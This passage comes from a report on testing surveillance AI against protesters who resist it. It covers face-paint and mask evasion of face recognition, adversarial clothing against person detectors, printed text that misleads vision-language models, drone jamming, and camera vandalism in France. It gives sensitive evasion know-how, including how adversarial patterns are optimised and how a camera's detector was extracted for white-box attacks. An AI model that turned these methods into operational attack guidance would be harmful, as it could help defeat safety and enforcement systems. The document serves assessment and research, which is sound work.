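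The gap is due partly to the difference between digital and real paint, and partly to the photographs. The volunteers sat for sharp, evenly lit pictures taken on the same day, so two bare-faced photographs of the same person were usually far more similar than the threshold required. Borsukiewicz and colleagues found that paint moved the scores well towards the threshold, but often not past it. The simulation had used press photographs taken in varied conditions, whose scores start closer to the threshold. Errors in applying the paint probably contributed little, because small digital changes in colour, width and angle altered the accuracy of most models by less than one percentage point.

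The 80% may also be too high for a watchlist search. Borsukiewicz and colleagues asked the models only whether two photographs showed the same person, and the snood results suggest that a face that looks less like its reference photograph is much harder to identify among thousands of strangers. Several volunteers could not unlock their own phones while painted, which the researchers attribute to a stricter threshold. They expect the patterns to work better against a very large database, but they did not test this.

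Even so, the result is modest for a method that had to be optimised on four neural networks and took five to ten minutes of painting per face. Borsukiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that covering the face would usually be simpler and give stronger anonymity. They present the paint as a way to make mass surveillance more expensive.

### Ordinary masks and the pandemic

Medical masks have had much larger tests, because border agencies wanted to recognise travellers who wore them during the pandemic. In July 2020, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) reported results for 89 algorithms written before the pandemic. The researchers, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), used 6.2 million visa and border photographs of a million people. They digitally added masks to the border photographs and compared them with the unmasked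 visa photographs.

With the threshold set to accept one impostor in 100,000, the best algorithms failed to match 0.3% of bare faces and about 5% of faces in the largest mask, which covered around 70% of the face. Other algorithms that were almost as good on bare faces failed to match 20% to 50% of masked ones. For the median algorithm, a mask worn below the nose multiplied the error rate by about ten, and one reaching nearly to the eyes multiplied it by 36.

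Developers quickly improved their algorithms' accuracy on masked faces. A chart from NIST (2020) shows the error rate falling from 43% before March to 5% in July. By November, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) had compared 65 newer algorithms with the earlier ones in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*. The median error rate on masked faces was about a quarter lower, and some developers had cut their error rates to a tenth of their earlier level. The best algorithms failed on between 2.4% and 5% of masked faces, about the same as the best algorithms' error rate on unmasked faces in mid-2017. Many others still failed on 10% to 40%.

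These figures are six years old. *FRTE Face Masks Effects* (2023), a commentary by the vendor Neurotechnology, describes NIST's evaluation as still ongoing in December 2023. The snood recordings provide more recent evidence on covered faces, though much less of it. The improvement in 2024 suggests that an ordinary medical mask would now do little to disguise someone from good software with a clear view of the eyes.

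NIST's travellers, however, were cooperating by facing the camera, and the software had to compare each of them with only one stored photograph. The masks were also digital, so the tests could not detect any problems that real masks cause for the camera. According to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition up to 96 percent accurate with masks*, one camera in a live trial in 2020 failed to capture an image on 14% of attempts with masked people, compared with 6% with unmasked people. In another 1% of masked cases, the software could not find the face in the image.

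Masks in watchlist photographs can also cause false matches. When both photographs showed a masked face, most algorithms in the November tests produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches at the same threshold. Police who put pictures of masked marchers from an earlier demonstration on a watchlist could therefore get many false alerts about other people in masks. Algorithms from two developers avoided this problem.

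Ngan and colleagues also warned that a second attempt might not help if an algorithm consistently fails on a masked face. Such a failure is a nuisance for a traveller at a passport gate, but it could help a marcher on the avenue get past one camera after another.

### Looking for the disguise itself

An AI enforcer could also try to detect that someone is disguised without identifying them. Presentation attack detection software judges whether a person is showing the camera something false, such as a rubber mask or a photograph of someone else. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested 82 such algorithms for NIST. Of these, 27 could check for evasion, in which a person tries to avoid being recognised, and the rest checked only for impersonation.

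The researchers set each algorithm to raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary photographs and counted the attacks it missed. The best algorithm for detecting protective face masks missed none, and the best for flexible silicone masks that cover the whole head missed 5%. NIST did not disclose the types that proved hard to detect, and for one of those the best algorithm missed 62%. A different algorithm could catch 99% of that type, but only if it also flagged 19% of ordinary photographs. No single algorithm was best across all the types, and averaging the scores of four good ones usually worked better than using the best of them alone.

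In a march of 100,000 people, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and a 19% rate would produce 19,000. Even a correct alarm doesn't identify the person. It can direct a drone or an officer towards them, which helps if three people in the crowd are wearing silicone masks, but hardly at all if half the crowd has scarves over their faces. Alarms are more useful where the law bans face coverings, because wearing one is then an offence in itself.

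Most customers buy this kind of software to stop fraud, so suppliers' figures need careful reading. An impostor trying to get into a bank account has to look like a particular customer and pass as genuine, while a marcher only has to avoid looking like themselves. The text of the testing standard on nlfnorm.cz requires every report to specify which kind of attacker the evaluation used. In NIST's tests, algorithms for detecting impersonation generally did better than those for detecting evasion, even when the attacks were the same. Newer work also concentrates on other threats. *UniAttackData Unified Physical Digital Attack Detection Challenge* (2025) drew 137 teams to a dataset with 54 types of attack, only 14 of them physical. NIST's photographs all showed a single cooperative person near the centre of the frame, a view that cameras seldom get of people in a crowd on an avenue.

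### Designing the test

To learn whether the cameras would find thirty disguised organisers, an assessor should start by filming people in real disguises, from the height and distance at which the police cameras work. Simulation can help narrow down a long list of patterns, provided that volunteers then wear the ones that remain. The assessor can test each new version of the software on the same recordings without filming anyone again, as Petrelli and colleagues showed.

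The trial needs many more people than most researchers have recruited. If 13 of 21 wearers are identified, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 79%. Estimating a rate to within five percentage points takes about 385 wearers, close to the 405 walkers in Mansfield's study. Recording extra walks by the same people is a poor substitute for recruiting more, because some people are much harder to identify than others. In Petrelli's trial, one white man was eight times as hard to identify as the easiest white woman, and nothing in the videos explained why. The volunteers should also resemble the population the system would be used on, since the hat with white light would seem very effective or useless depending on who wore it.

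The assessor should use a watchlist as long as the real one, with photographs of the age and quality that police hold. They should also fix the configuration and threshold before seeing any results. Choosing the best configuration afterwards raised the figure for white wearers of the line-patterned snood from 62% to 76%, and for black wearers from zero to 62%. Testing several models is still worthwhile, because the police may change supplier and because accuracy against the best painted pattern ranged from 49% to 97% depending on the model.

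Covering the whole face is the natural baseline for judging these disguises. A balaclava and dark glasses cost a few pounds and leave any face recognition software almost nothing to compare, so identification would have to come from the person's gait, phone or clothing. If most of the thirty organisers can march with their faces covered, the system's performance against makeup hardly matters. Subtler disguises matter when a covered face would attract police attention, for example at the railway station before the crowd has formed.

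This changes the ranking of the three resisting populations. The published results do not show that expert help makes evading face recognition much more effective, as had seemed likely. The patterns optimised on neural networks left average accuracy at 80% or more in a simple comparison of two photographs, while a printed snood cut identification to 20% on a list of 3,000. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but an organised crowd with plain scarves and glasses could probably disrupt face recognition at least as much as one with expert help. Scarves would not hide anyone's body from a person detector, and expert help may matter more there.

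## Testing person detection against adversarial clothing and camouflage

Protesters who want to escape drones clearing a street have to disguise their bodies as well as their faces. Most researchers have tried to disguise the body with printed clothing.

### How a pattern lowers a score

A person detector scores rectangular boxes within an image, many of which overlap. When several boxes above the threshold cover the same figure, the detector usually keeps only the highest-scoring one. A marcher goes undetected when every box around them scores below the threshold.

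A pattern that achieves this in one photograph is of little use, because the marcher will turn, the cloth will fold and the light will change. Designers therefore look for the pattern *T* that minimises the average score over many simulated scenes:

E*ₛ*[ *L*(*R*(*T*, *s*)) ]

A scene *s* is a combination of pose, camera angle, distance, lighting and background. *R*(*T*, *s*) is the computer-generated picture of a person wearing the pattern in that scene, *L* is the detector's confidence in the box that best fits the person, and E*ₛ* is the average over scenes. Software works out which small changes to the pattern would reduce the average, makes them, and repeats with new scenes. This is the method used on the toy detector, except that a single pattern now has to work across all the scenes.

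In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) adapted the average for video by simulating a whole walk and giving more weight to the frames in which the detector was most confident. For two frames scoring 0.9 and 0.1, their formula would give the first 83% of the weight, so the software would work mainly on the moment when the walker is easiest to detect.

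### What counts as a miss

The attack success rate in these studies is usually the share of frames in which the detector misses the wearer, but the definition of a miss varies. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) counted the clothing as successful in a frame if no "person" box had both a confidence above 0.5 and an overlap above 0.5 with the box marking the wearer's true position. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

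Under this rule, a confident box around only the top 45% of a marcher's body counts as a successful evasion, even though it would lead a drone to the marcher. Such cases can be common. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a 2022 clothing design in simulation against Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector. The design succeeded on 62% of images when a detection required an overlap of 0.5, but on only 8% when any overlap above 0.01 was enough. So on more than half of the images, the detector found the wearer but drew the box inaccurately.

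Yan and colleagues' own design scored 93% under both rules, so poor boxes don't explain every success. Zhou and colleagues also used a stricter rule, which counted a box as a detection if it had a confidence of 0.3 and an overlap of 0.1. An assessor should prefer a rule of this kind, because an AI enforcer can reach someone with only a rough location.

### From a patch to a whole outfit

Early designs were square patches that covered part of the torso. One of the defences engineers developed against them is Feature Norm Clip, which caps the unusually large values that such patches tend to produce inside a network. Zhang and colleagues tested it against increasingly large patches. They measured average precision, which summarises how many of the people present a detector finds and how well it avoids false detections. A perfect score is 100%.

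With a patch of the usual size, the defended detector kept an average precision above 53%, compared with 37% for the undefended one. Later tests used a patch with sides 50% longer. For a person whose bounding box measures 1.8 by 0.6 metres, that means a 57-centimetre square instead of a 38-centimetre one. Average precision stayed above 60% against a large patch designed without the defence in mind, but a large patch designed against the defended detector eliminated the defence's benefit. The larger patch had no more pixels than the smaller one, so the extra area made the difference. It probably allowed the patch to lower the score through many moderate values, which the cap doesn't affect, instead of a few extreme ones.

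A defence that passes a test with a fixed patch can still fail against an opponent who has studied the defence and can cover more cloth with a pattern. Marchers could wear the pattern instead of carrying it on a large board, because clothes cover more of the body than any patch. Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *AdvTiles*, found that a single patch from 2019 hid its simulated wearer from the YOLOv5 detector in 12.6% of images, no better than random camouflage. Repeating the same patch all over the clothes raised the figure to 62.1%.

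Zhang and colleagues then printed patterns on shirts and trousers. They designed one outfit to evade the plain Faster R-CNN detector, and another to evade three versions at once: the plain one, one with Feature Norm Clip, and one trained on deliberately altered pictures, a method called adversarial training. Two actors wore each outfit and turned in a circle four metres from a camera.

| Defence added to Faster R-CNN | Frames missed, outfit designed on the plain detector | Frames missed, outfit designed on three versions |
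|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96% |
| Adversarial training | 5% | 65% |
| IDBD (suppresses unusually busy areas) | 25% | 70% |
| UDF (adds a protective frame to the picture) | 73% | 81% |
| LGS (smooths sharp changes in brightness) | 28% | 83% |
| Jedi (finds busy areas and paints over them) | 79% | 88% |
| APE (filters unusual values inside the network) | 92% | 95% |
| SAC (finds patches and removes them) | 96% | 96% |
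| NAPGuard (finds patches) | 96% | 96% |
| Feature Norm Clip | 95% | 98% |

Adversarial training worked very well against the first outfit but not against the second, whose designers had taken it into account. Two other defences, IDBD and LGS, failed about three times as often against the second outfit as against the first, although the designers had not used either of them. So an operator can't rely on keeping the choice of defence secret. The two defences that look for a patch on a person gave exactly the same figures as the undefended detector, presumably because they detected no patch.

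These results come from a small test of an old detector. Faster R-CNN dates from 2015, and the team tested FCOS, from 2019, only in simulation. The designers had full access to the plain detector on which all nine defended versions were based. All the percentages are multiples of 1/128, so they may rest on as few as 128 frames. The two actors were in their twenties and between 178 and 188 centimetres tall. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020), a review of wearable attacks, had criticised this sort of sample five years earlier. It found that clothing tests rarely varied the wearer's height and weight or the way the clothes were worn, according to VentureBeat's *Study finds that few researchers thoroughly test adversarial attacks on surveillance AI* (2020).

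### From the side, from above and in the dark

A marcher who turns sideways shows the camera less of the pattern. In Zhang's test, most defences worked best when the wearer was side-on to the camera. When the wearer faced the camera, the outfit defeated every defence more than 80% of the time.

Wang and colleagues, some of whom work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, tried to remove this weakness. They built a camouflage pattern out of small tiles, using software to choose the tiles and their arrangement. In simulation, the pattern succeeded more than 95% of the time from every direction they tested at ground level, and 89% of the time with the camera raised by 30 degrees. On real clothes, it succeeded more than 90% of the time at most angles around the wearer, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect.

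Distance weakened the pattern more, with simulated success falling from 96% at three metres to 61% at nine. Success with random camouflage rose from 17% to 32% over the same range, because the detector was less reliable on small figures whatever they wore. The special pattern's advantage therefore shrank from 79 percentage points to 29. Cameras on lamp posts along the avenue would often be more than nine metres from the marchers, although many would record more detail than the small images in this test.

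Drones often carry thermal cameras too, and a printed pattern doesn't change the heat a body gives off. In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) combined printed cloth with areas of a second material that changes how the wearer looks to a thermal camera. They collected 5,220 pairs of visible and thermal images of five volunteers, indoors and outdoors, at distances of 2 to 15 metres.

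The adversarial clothing evaded detection an average of 99.6% of the time in simulation and 71.0% with real clothes. The team also filmed people in ordinary clothes, and the detectors missed them about 14% of the time, compared with less than half a percent in simulation. The adversarial clothing therefore accounted for about 57 of the 71 percentage points. *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples* (2019) had called for baselines of this kind after finding that small changes to a scene could greatly alter an attack's results.

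Some of the systems that Zhu and colleagues tested combine the visible and thermal images before deciding whether someone is there. An operator could instead run a separate detector on each image. The clothing defeated the visible-image detector 61% of the time and the thermal one 64% of the time. If the operator acts when either detector finds someone, the wearer has to defeat both at the same moment. That would happen between 26% and 61% of the time, depending on how often both detectors fail together.

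### Detectors the designer never saw

Marchers may not know which detector the police use, and the police can replace it. Results in the recent studies differ widely on how well a pattern designed to fool one detector works against others.

| Study | Designed on | Tested on | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | YOLOv3 (2018) | YOLOv8 (2023) | 95% simulated, 84% real clothes |
| Wang and colleagues | YOLOv8 (2023) | YOLO26 (2026) | 63% simulated |
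| Yan and colleagues | Faster R-CNN (2015) | YOLOv9 (2024) | 56% simulated |
| Yan and colleagues | YOLOv8 (2023) | YOLOv9 (2024) | 14% simulated |

Similarity between detectors is a poor guide to whether a pattern made for one will fool another. YOLOv8 and YOLOv9 belong to the same family, but Yan and colleagues' pattern for the much older Faster R-CNN worked four times as well against YOLOv9 as their pattern for YOLOv8 did.

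Designing a pattern against several detectors at once seems to help. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, patterns made for a single detector that combines visible and thermal images succeeded at most 1% of the time against a separate pair of YOLOv11 detectors. A pattern made for all of these detectors succeeded between 76% and 99% of the time against four systems not used in its design. Those four systems were based on work from 2016 to 2020, so the simulations did not test how well the pattern transfers to newer ones.

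An assessor should also be careful when comparing designs. Three of these teams compared their own design with the same 2023 camouflage, which scored 74% in Wang and colleagues' simulation, 41% in Zhou and colleagues' and under 4% in Yan and colleagues'. The teams used different detectors and viewpoints, which may explain most of the spread. In each case, the team's own design scored much higher than the 2023 camouflage.

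### From a frame to a walk

A marcher who takes 20 seconds to cross the view of a camera recording ten frames a second appears in 200 frames. If adversarial clothing hides the marcher in 96% of them, the detector still finds the marcher about eight times, and one detection may be enough to send a drone. If the misses were independent, the marcher would have about a 0.03% chance of going undetected in all 200 frames.

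Zhou and colleagues measured this difference by recording 200 clips of people in their printed clothes. The detector missed the wearer in 86.2% of frames, but it missed them for the whole clip in only 39.6% of clips. The rule for a whole clip was somewhat stricter than the rule for a frame. If the misses had been independent, the share of clips with no detections would have fallen to about 40% after only six frames, so the detections must have been concentrated in certain clips.

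The frame-level figure can also hide large differences between designs. An outfit designed without the special weighting for video evaded detection in 71% of real frames, down from 86%, but the share of clips without a detection fell from 40% to 4%. Leaving off the patterned hat reduced that share from 40% to 12.5%, probably because the head is a strong sign of a person.

Most surveillance systems pass the detector's boxes to a tracker, which links boxes from successive frames into a path. Trackers often ignore isolated boxes to avoid following every false alarm, and this could help the marcher. If the tracker in the 200-frame example needed three detections in a row, and each frame independently had a 4% chance of a detection, the tracker would have only about a 1% chance of picking up the marcher during those 200 frames. But detections are unlikely to be independent. Someone who turns to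 talk to a friend shows the camera their side for a second or two, which can easily produce three detections in a row. Once the tracker has a path, it can predict where the person will be next and keep following them through several missed frames. It may also have started following them at the railway station, before they put the shirt on.

Clothing is even less suited to hiding the march itself. If all 100,000 marchers wore an outfit that hid the wearer in 86% of frames, the detector would still mark about 14,000 people at any moment, more than enough to show that the avenue was full. The outfit would be more useful to an organiser leaving alone by a side street, past one or two cameras.

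### Shirts on sale

Several companies sell clothing that they say confuses AI cameras, but few independent tests have measured how often it works. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, the security writer Schneier (2026) worries that such garments are "mostly security theater" and points out that even a tested design may stop working when the software changes. Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion* reports that NtechLab, a face recognition supplier, ran its software on a promotional video from the Italian clothing brand Cap_able and said it detected every face. NtechLab has an interest in that result, but Cap_able had chosen the video.

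In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes watching a shirt by the artist Simon Weckert confuse such cameras. A demonstration like this can show that a garment sometimes works, but an assessor needs to know how often it fails.

The most ambitious product so far is noRecognition, a clothing line that the security researcher Bill Swearingen presented in August 2026. He ran 31.7 million digital tests and told Fast Company Middle East that beating a single model was a solved problem, but finding one pattern that works against many was not (*AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?*, 2026). By 4 September, 1,138 people had pledged $194,103 for the garments (rawveg, *The Camouflage Hoodie*, 2026).

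Swearingen also obtained a detector from cameras made by Flock Safety, whose licence-plate readers operate in thousands of American communities. The amateur-radio blog post *DarkCogswell* (hamradio.my, 2026) reports that patterns covering the whole garment beat this detector in 148 of 240 simulated trials, or 62%. The project also tests a plain black garment of the same size, to separate the effect of the pattern from that of covering the body. The post does not give the black garment's score against the Flock detector, so the pattern's contribution is unclear. Another test used a car wrapped in a pattern. TechSpot notes that the camera still records the person or object wearing the pattern.

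The extraction of the detector may matter more to an assessor than the 62%. One person working from home got white-box access, which has often seemed unrealistic for protesters, from equipment in use on the street. It is therefore reasonable to test against the expert-backed population, at least where the detector runs inside the camera rather than on a distant server.

Swearingen keeps the strongest patterns off the internet so that camera operators cannot train on them, and plans to generate a separate pattern for each buyer. This makes it harder for the police to adapt, but it also gives up much of the advantage of easy copying, since 5,000 marchers can't download a secret design.

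### Somersaults and a cardboard box

People may not need a special pattern to evade detection. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a trial by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Engineers spent six days training a detection system on marines who walked around in front of it. Then eight marines tried to approach and touch it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two shuffled along under a cardboard box, and one walked up disguised as a fir tree.

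This is an official's recollection of one small trial, and it doesn't provide a failure rate for any system in use today. But it shows a weakness that the clothing studies do not test. The system had learned what walking marines look like, and the marines stopped looking like that. They did not need a printer or access to the system's internals. A human guard would have noticed them at once, so such tricks are most useful against an enforcer that works without people.

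Engineers could have added somersaults and boxes to the training data the next day, but they would then have had to guess what the marines would try next. A crowd could hardly cross a city using these tricks, but a few people might use them to reach a camera or a parked drone. A good test should therefore give some volunteers shirts printed with adversarial patterns, and give others a goal and let them choose how to evade detection.

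### Software that can read

An AI enforcer might instead use a vision-language model, a general-purpose system that answers questions about images. Its operator could ask whether anyone is trying to hide, or whether anything on the avenue looks odd. The model would probably flag a box that crosses a square on its own, although no one is known to have tried the marines' tricks on such a model.

General models are slower and more expensive to run than detectors, so an operator might use a detector on every frame and send only the flagged areas to the larger model. The larger model would then never process the image of a marcher whom the detector missed. Sending it whole frames every few seconds would avoid this problem, but the people in them would be small and partly hidden by others, and scenes like that often misled the models in Kelly and colleagues' tests.

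The clothing studies tested their patterns on ordinary detectors, and the patterns may or may not work on a model with a different design and much broader training. Unlike a simple detector, a model that reads text can also be misled by written words. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, and their image model CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano and colleagues changed the behavior of a small robotic vehicle controlled by a vision-language model by placing misleading printed signs in its view. Their signs also misled models that were choosing a landing place for a drone or picking out a vehicle from the air, in tests that were mostly simulated.

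Those experiments were about driving, landing and vehicles, so they do not establish how often a printed message would hide a person, but they do mean that an assessor should include text in the tests. According to rawveg, Swearingen tried shirts printed with words against ordinary detectors and gave them up as a dead end, as one would expect with software that cannot read. The same shirt could have a different effect on a model that can read. If an operator ran both kinds of software and acted on either alarm, marchers would have to beat both, much as with the visible and thermal cameras.

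Searching by verbal description also makes unusual clothing easier to find. Schneier (2026) notes in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* that American police have used Flock's network at least hundreds of times to look for people by description, such as a man in a black and white hat. A shirt covered in dense geometric shapes is easy to describe. If its pattern is unique to one buyer, the police could follow it from camera to camera much as they follow a licence plate.

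## Testing against jamming, blocked sensors and damaged machines

Marchers who cannot hide from AI enforcers may try to disable them. They could jam the radio signals that carry commands, video and navigation data, block the sensors that record the scene, or damage the machines themselves. An assessor should test each kind of attack separately, because a defence against one may not stop the others. For example, a drone that resists jamming may still fail to record if someone paints over its camera lens.

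### Why a jammed drone fails

A remotely piloted drone sends video to its pilot, and the pilot sends commands back. Many drones also use satellite signals to work out where they are. A radio receiver can pick out the signal it needs only if that signal is strong enough compared with everything else arriving at the same time:

*S* / (*N* + *J*) > *q*

where *S* is the strength of the wanted signal, *N* the ordinary background noise, *J* the jamming and *q* the lowest ratio at which the receiver works. Jamming doesn't damage the drone or alter its software. It only has to raise *J* until the ratio falls below *q*.

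What the drone does next depends on its programming. According to ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025), a study of Myanmar by an organisation that monitors conflicts, a drone that loses contact with its pilot may crash, fly back to its starting point, or hover until its battery runs out. Any of these would take it out of action over the avenue, but a crash could also kill someone. In November 2023, the Myanmar army jammed a resistance drone carrying a bomb. The drone fell on a monastery, destroyed it and injured a novice monk.

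If a drone loses the satellite signal, a pilot with a clear video picture can still steer it by landmarks, but a drone following a programmed route can no longer determine its position. Spoofing, which means sending false satellite signals, can be worse than blocking the real ones because the drone may calculate the wrong position and keep flying.

### What autonomy fixes and what it brings back

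A drone can estimate its position without satellites by measuring its own acceleration and rotation, which is called inertial navigation. This method uses no outside signal that could be jammed, but small errors build up quickly. A constant error of *a* in the measured acceleration makes the estimated position wrong by ½*at*² after *t* seconds. If *a* is 0.01 metres per second squared, the estimate is off by 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten.

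Visual navigation can correct that drift by comparing the camera's view with stored images or by following features on the ground. It works less well in darkness, smoke or fog, and it makes the drone's estimate of its position depend on a sensor that people can block.

Neither method replaces the pilot. A drone operating without the control link needs software that can find people, choose a response and follow them, and that software has the weaknesses described in the last two sections. Someone in a patterned shirt may escape a person detector, but a pilot watching the video would notice them immediately. Jamming could therefore help marchers even against an autonomous drone, if it removes a human who would have corrected the software's mistakes. An assessor should test the drone with the link switched off and volunteers wearing adversarial clothing.

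An autonomous drone that has lost its link can't receive a new watchlist or an order to stop. If the court lifts the march ban at noon, a drone that left at 11:50 may keep enforcing it. The drone also must carry its detector and watchlist on board, so anyone who captures it may gain the white-box access that Swearingen got from a Flock camera.

Fibre-optic cable is a simpler way to counter jamming. The drone unwinds a thin cable as it flies, and commands and video travel through it, so radio noise cannot disrupt them. However, the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, particularly among lamp posts and trees. The drone also still needs a human pilot, who may refuse to attack the marchers. Autonomy is therefore more useful against jamming for a ruler trying to do without human cooperation.

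### Who jams whom in Myanmar

Myanmar's civil war provides recent evidence on jamming between a government and its armed opponents, and most of it favours the government. After the army seized power in 2021, resistance groups converted commercial and agricultural drones into weapons. By mid-2025, ACLED had recorded more than 2,100 drone strikes by these groups and about 570 by the army.

*How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight* (Arnold, 2026) reports that until 2023 the army had too few jammers to hold the resistance back. After losing much of the north to an offensive that began late that year, the army distributed sophisticated Russian and Chinese jammers in bulk. These protected its fortified positions and main supply routes but did not end the resistance's use of drones.

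The effect of jamming varied with a group's money and skill. One small group told ACLED that it had lost seven drones to jammers and gone back to fighting on the ground, while richer groups found ways around the jamming. When the army left its jammers on during the siege of its last base in the town of Falam, the attackers captured the base with small arms instead of drones. Jamming was only one reason resistance drone strikes declined. China also restricted exports of drones and parts, and the price of an agricultural drone rose from about $3,000 in 2023 to $6,250.

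An assessor of AI enforcers needs evidence on the opposite case, in which the resistance jams the state's drones, but there is less of it. Arnold reports that resistance groups bought commercial jammers but could not use them comprehensively, because the army had access to better technology. The army was also protecting its drones against jamming. Conflict Armament Research's *European components used to harden Myanmar weaponised drones* (2025) documents two navigation modules designed to resist jamming and spoofing, which investigators examined after they were recovered from downed army drones, and evidence of a third. The drones came down despite carrying these modules, but the investigators do not explain why.

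Burma News International's *Arakan Army Uses Electronic Warfare to Neutralize Junta Drones in Magway Region* (September 2026) reports that the Arakan Army, one of the strongest resistance armies, repeatedly brought down strike and supply drones near an air defence base it was besieging. The report relies on local military sources and doesn't give the number of drones launched or lost, so a success rate can't be calculated from it.

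Kannan (2026), in *The Growing Drone Wars In Myanmar*, cites a count of 55 drone strikes between 1 January and 25 February, 40 of them by Myanmar's army, and concludes that the resistance still lacks enough jammers.

The war in Ukraine shows how quickly a countermeasure to jamming can spread between armies backed by large industries. Arnold writes that Russia and Ukraine have used millions of drones, and that fibre-optic models were reshaping the fighting by late 2024. He found no similar shift in Myanmar, even during 2025. The Indian brigadier Narang (2025), however, reports that Myanmar's resistance adopted fibre-optic drones to evade the army's jammers. Both accounts could be right if only a few groups used them.

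Marchers are much worse placed to jam than either army. Myanmar's resistance groups hold territory, have smuggling routes and accept heavy casualties, and they still could not jam comprehensively. Anyone with suitable equipment can also locate a jammer by its signal, which is more dangerous on a city street than in the jungle. This suggests that tests should include jamming for the expert-backed population, and perhaps for a well-funded organised one, but it would be odd to assume that the casual population would use it.

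Governments can also use jamming against protesters. Marchers depend on phones to share camera positions, warn each other about drones and change their route. Myanmar's generals shut down mobile internet after the coup, and Iran's government reportedly jammed satellite internet terminals during a nationwide blackout in January 2026. An assessor who lets volunteers coordinate by phone throughout a trial may therefore overestimate how well a real population could resist. But a government that jams signals around a march can also cut off its own drones, unless the drones have protected links or can operate without one.

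### How many French cameras were out of action

Fixed cameras are easier targets than drones. France had more than 4,000 automatic speed cameras when the yellow vest protests began in November 2018. Many rural drivers were already angry that the speed limit on most two-way roads outside towns had been cut from 90 to 80 km/h that July. People across the country covered, painted or burned the cameras.

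Estimates of the damage differ widely, mostly because they measure different things. The Local's *Dozens of France's new 'invincible' speed cameras have already been vandalised* (2019) reports that ministers once put the share of fixed cameras vandalised at about 80%. Highways Magazine's *Rise in French road deaths blamed on speed camera vandalism* (2019) reports that three quarters were out of use. But the interior ministry rejected the 75% figure in its reply to a parliamentary question from Naegelen (*Sécurité routière*) and put the share destroyed at 25%. It said that 83% of the damage was graffiti, which crews cleaned off within three days, and that the great majority of cameras had kept working.

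The most useful figure for an assessor is availability, the share of cameras working at a given time. A budget report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, put it at 67.8% in March 2019, against the 93% the government had planned. About a third of the cameras were not working, fewer than the headlines implied but more than the ministry's answer suggested.

By December 2019, availability had recovered to 82.3%, but the fleet had shrunk by 334 cameras over the year, to 4,094. The working cameras were only about 76% of the previous year's fleet. An operator can make availability look better by removing wrecked machines from the count, so the assessor should divide by the original number of machines.

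Repair time matters as much as the number of attacks. If both are steady, then

average number out of action = attacks per day × days to restore

The ministry's reply in *Dégradations des radars automatiques* (Gouttefarde, 2018) counted 24,160 cases of light damage and 1,663 destroyed cameras between January 2017 and January 2021. If light damage took three days to repair, it would have kept an average of about 50 cameras out of action, or roughly 1% of the fleet. If a destroyed camera took a year to replace, destruction would have kept about 415 out of action, even though light damage was about fifteen times as common.

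A year is a reasonable guess. Nearly a quarter of the fixed cameras were destroyed between November 2018 and March 2019. Crews finished removing the wrecked cameras at the end of 2019 and finished replacing them at the end of 2020, except on motorways, where replacement took longer.

The replacements stood on masts that held the cabin 2.6 metres above the ground. The ministry also told Cazenove, in *La protection des radars fixes*, that police were using surveillance cameras to watch the most frequently attacked sites and that courts had sent some repeat offenders to prison. Vandals had still damaged dozens of the new models by August 2019, The Local reports. By 2022, damage had fallen almost to its 2016 level, according to the ministry's reply to Lelouis (2023), in *Sur l'ampleur de dégradation des radars*. The protests had also died down by then, so it is hard to tell how much the taller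 masts and the arrests contributed.

Even this simple form of automated enforcement needed people to clean, rebuild and guard it. A ruler who automates policing but not repair would still depend on technicians, who could refuse to work.

### What drivers did

Recorded offences fell as the damage increased. ONISR's *En 2018, une baisse « mécanique » des infractions routières, mais des comportements dangereux* (2019), a statement from France's road safety observatory, reports that automatic cameras recorded 13.6 million speeding offences in 2018, down from 16.6 million in 2017. Total recorded speeding offences fell another 9.8% in 2019, according to ONISR (2020).

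Many of the vandalised cameras still measured speeds but could no longer identify drivers, so they issued no fines. Their data showed four times as much speeding as before the damage, and cameras that still worked also recorded a significant increase. The state was lucky to have this information. If a disabled AI enforcer records nothing, its operator may mistake a fall in detections for a fall in resistance.

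Speeds across the wider road network changed less. ONISR's *Bilan à 12 mois de la mesure d'abaissement de la vitesse maximale* (2019) reports data from permanent sensors at 50 points on two-way rural roads. Average car speeds fell by 3.9 km/h after the limit was cut, then rose by about 1 km/h once the vandalism began, so roughly three quarters of the reduction remained. This is compatible with a fourfold increase in speeding near cameras, because the average may barely change if the share of drivers over the limit rises from 2% to 8% while most traffic moves as before.

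ONISR estimated the number of deaths from the vandalism in two ways. Compared with the average for previous years, there were 30 fewer deaths a month in the first four months of the lower speed limit and 11 fewer a month in the next eight. Attributing the whole difference between the two periods to the vandalism gives about 150 deaths. An estimate based only on the rise in average speed gives 40. The first method assumes that the early gains would have continued, which is questionable after only four months.

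Annual figures cannot show what effect the damage had. Mainland France had 3,239 road deaths in 2019, almost the same as the 3,248 in 2018. ONISR's *Observatoire des vitesses* (2020) found that average speeds on two- and three-lane roads outside towns were 4 km/h lower in 2019. But the lower speed limit applied for all of 2019 and only half of 2018, so it could have hidden the effect of the damage.

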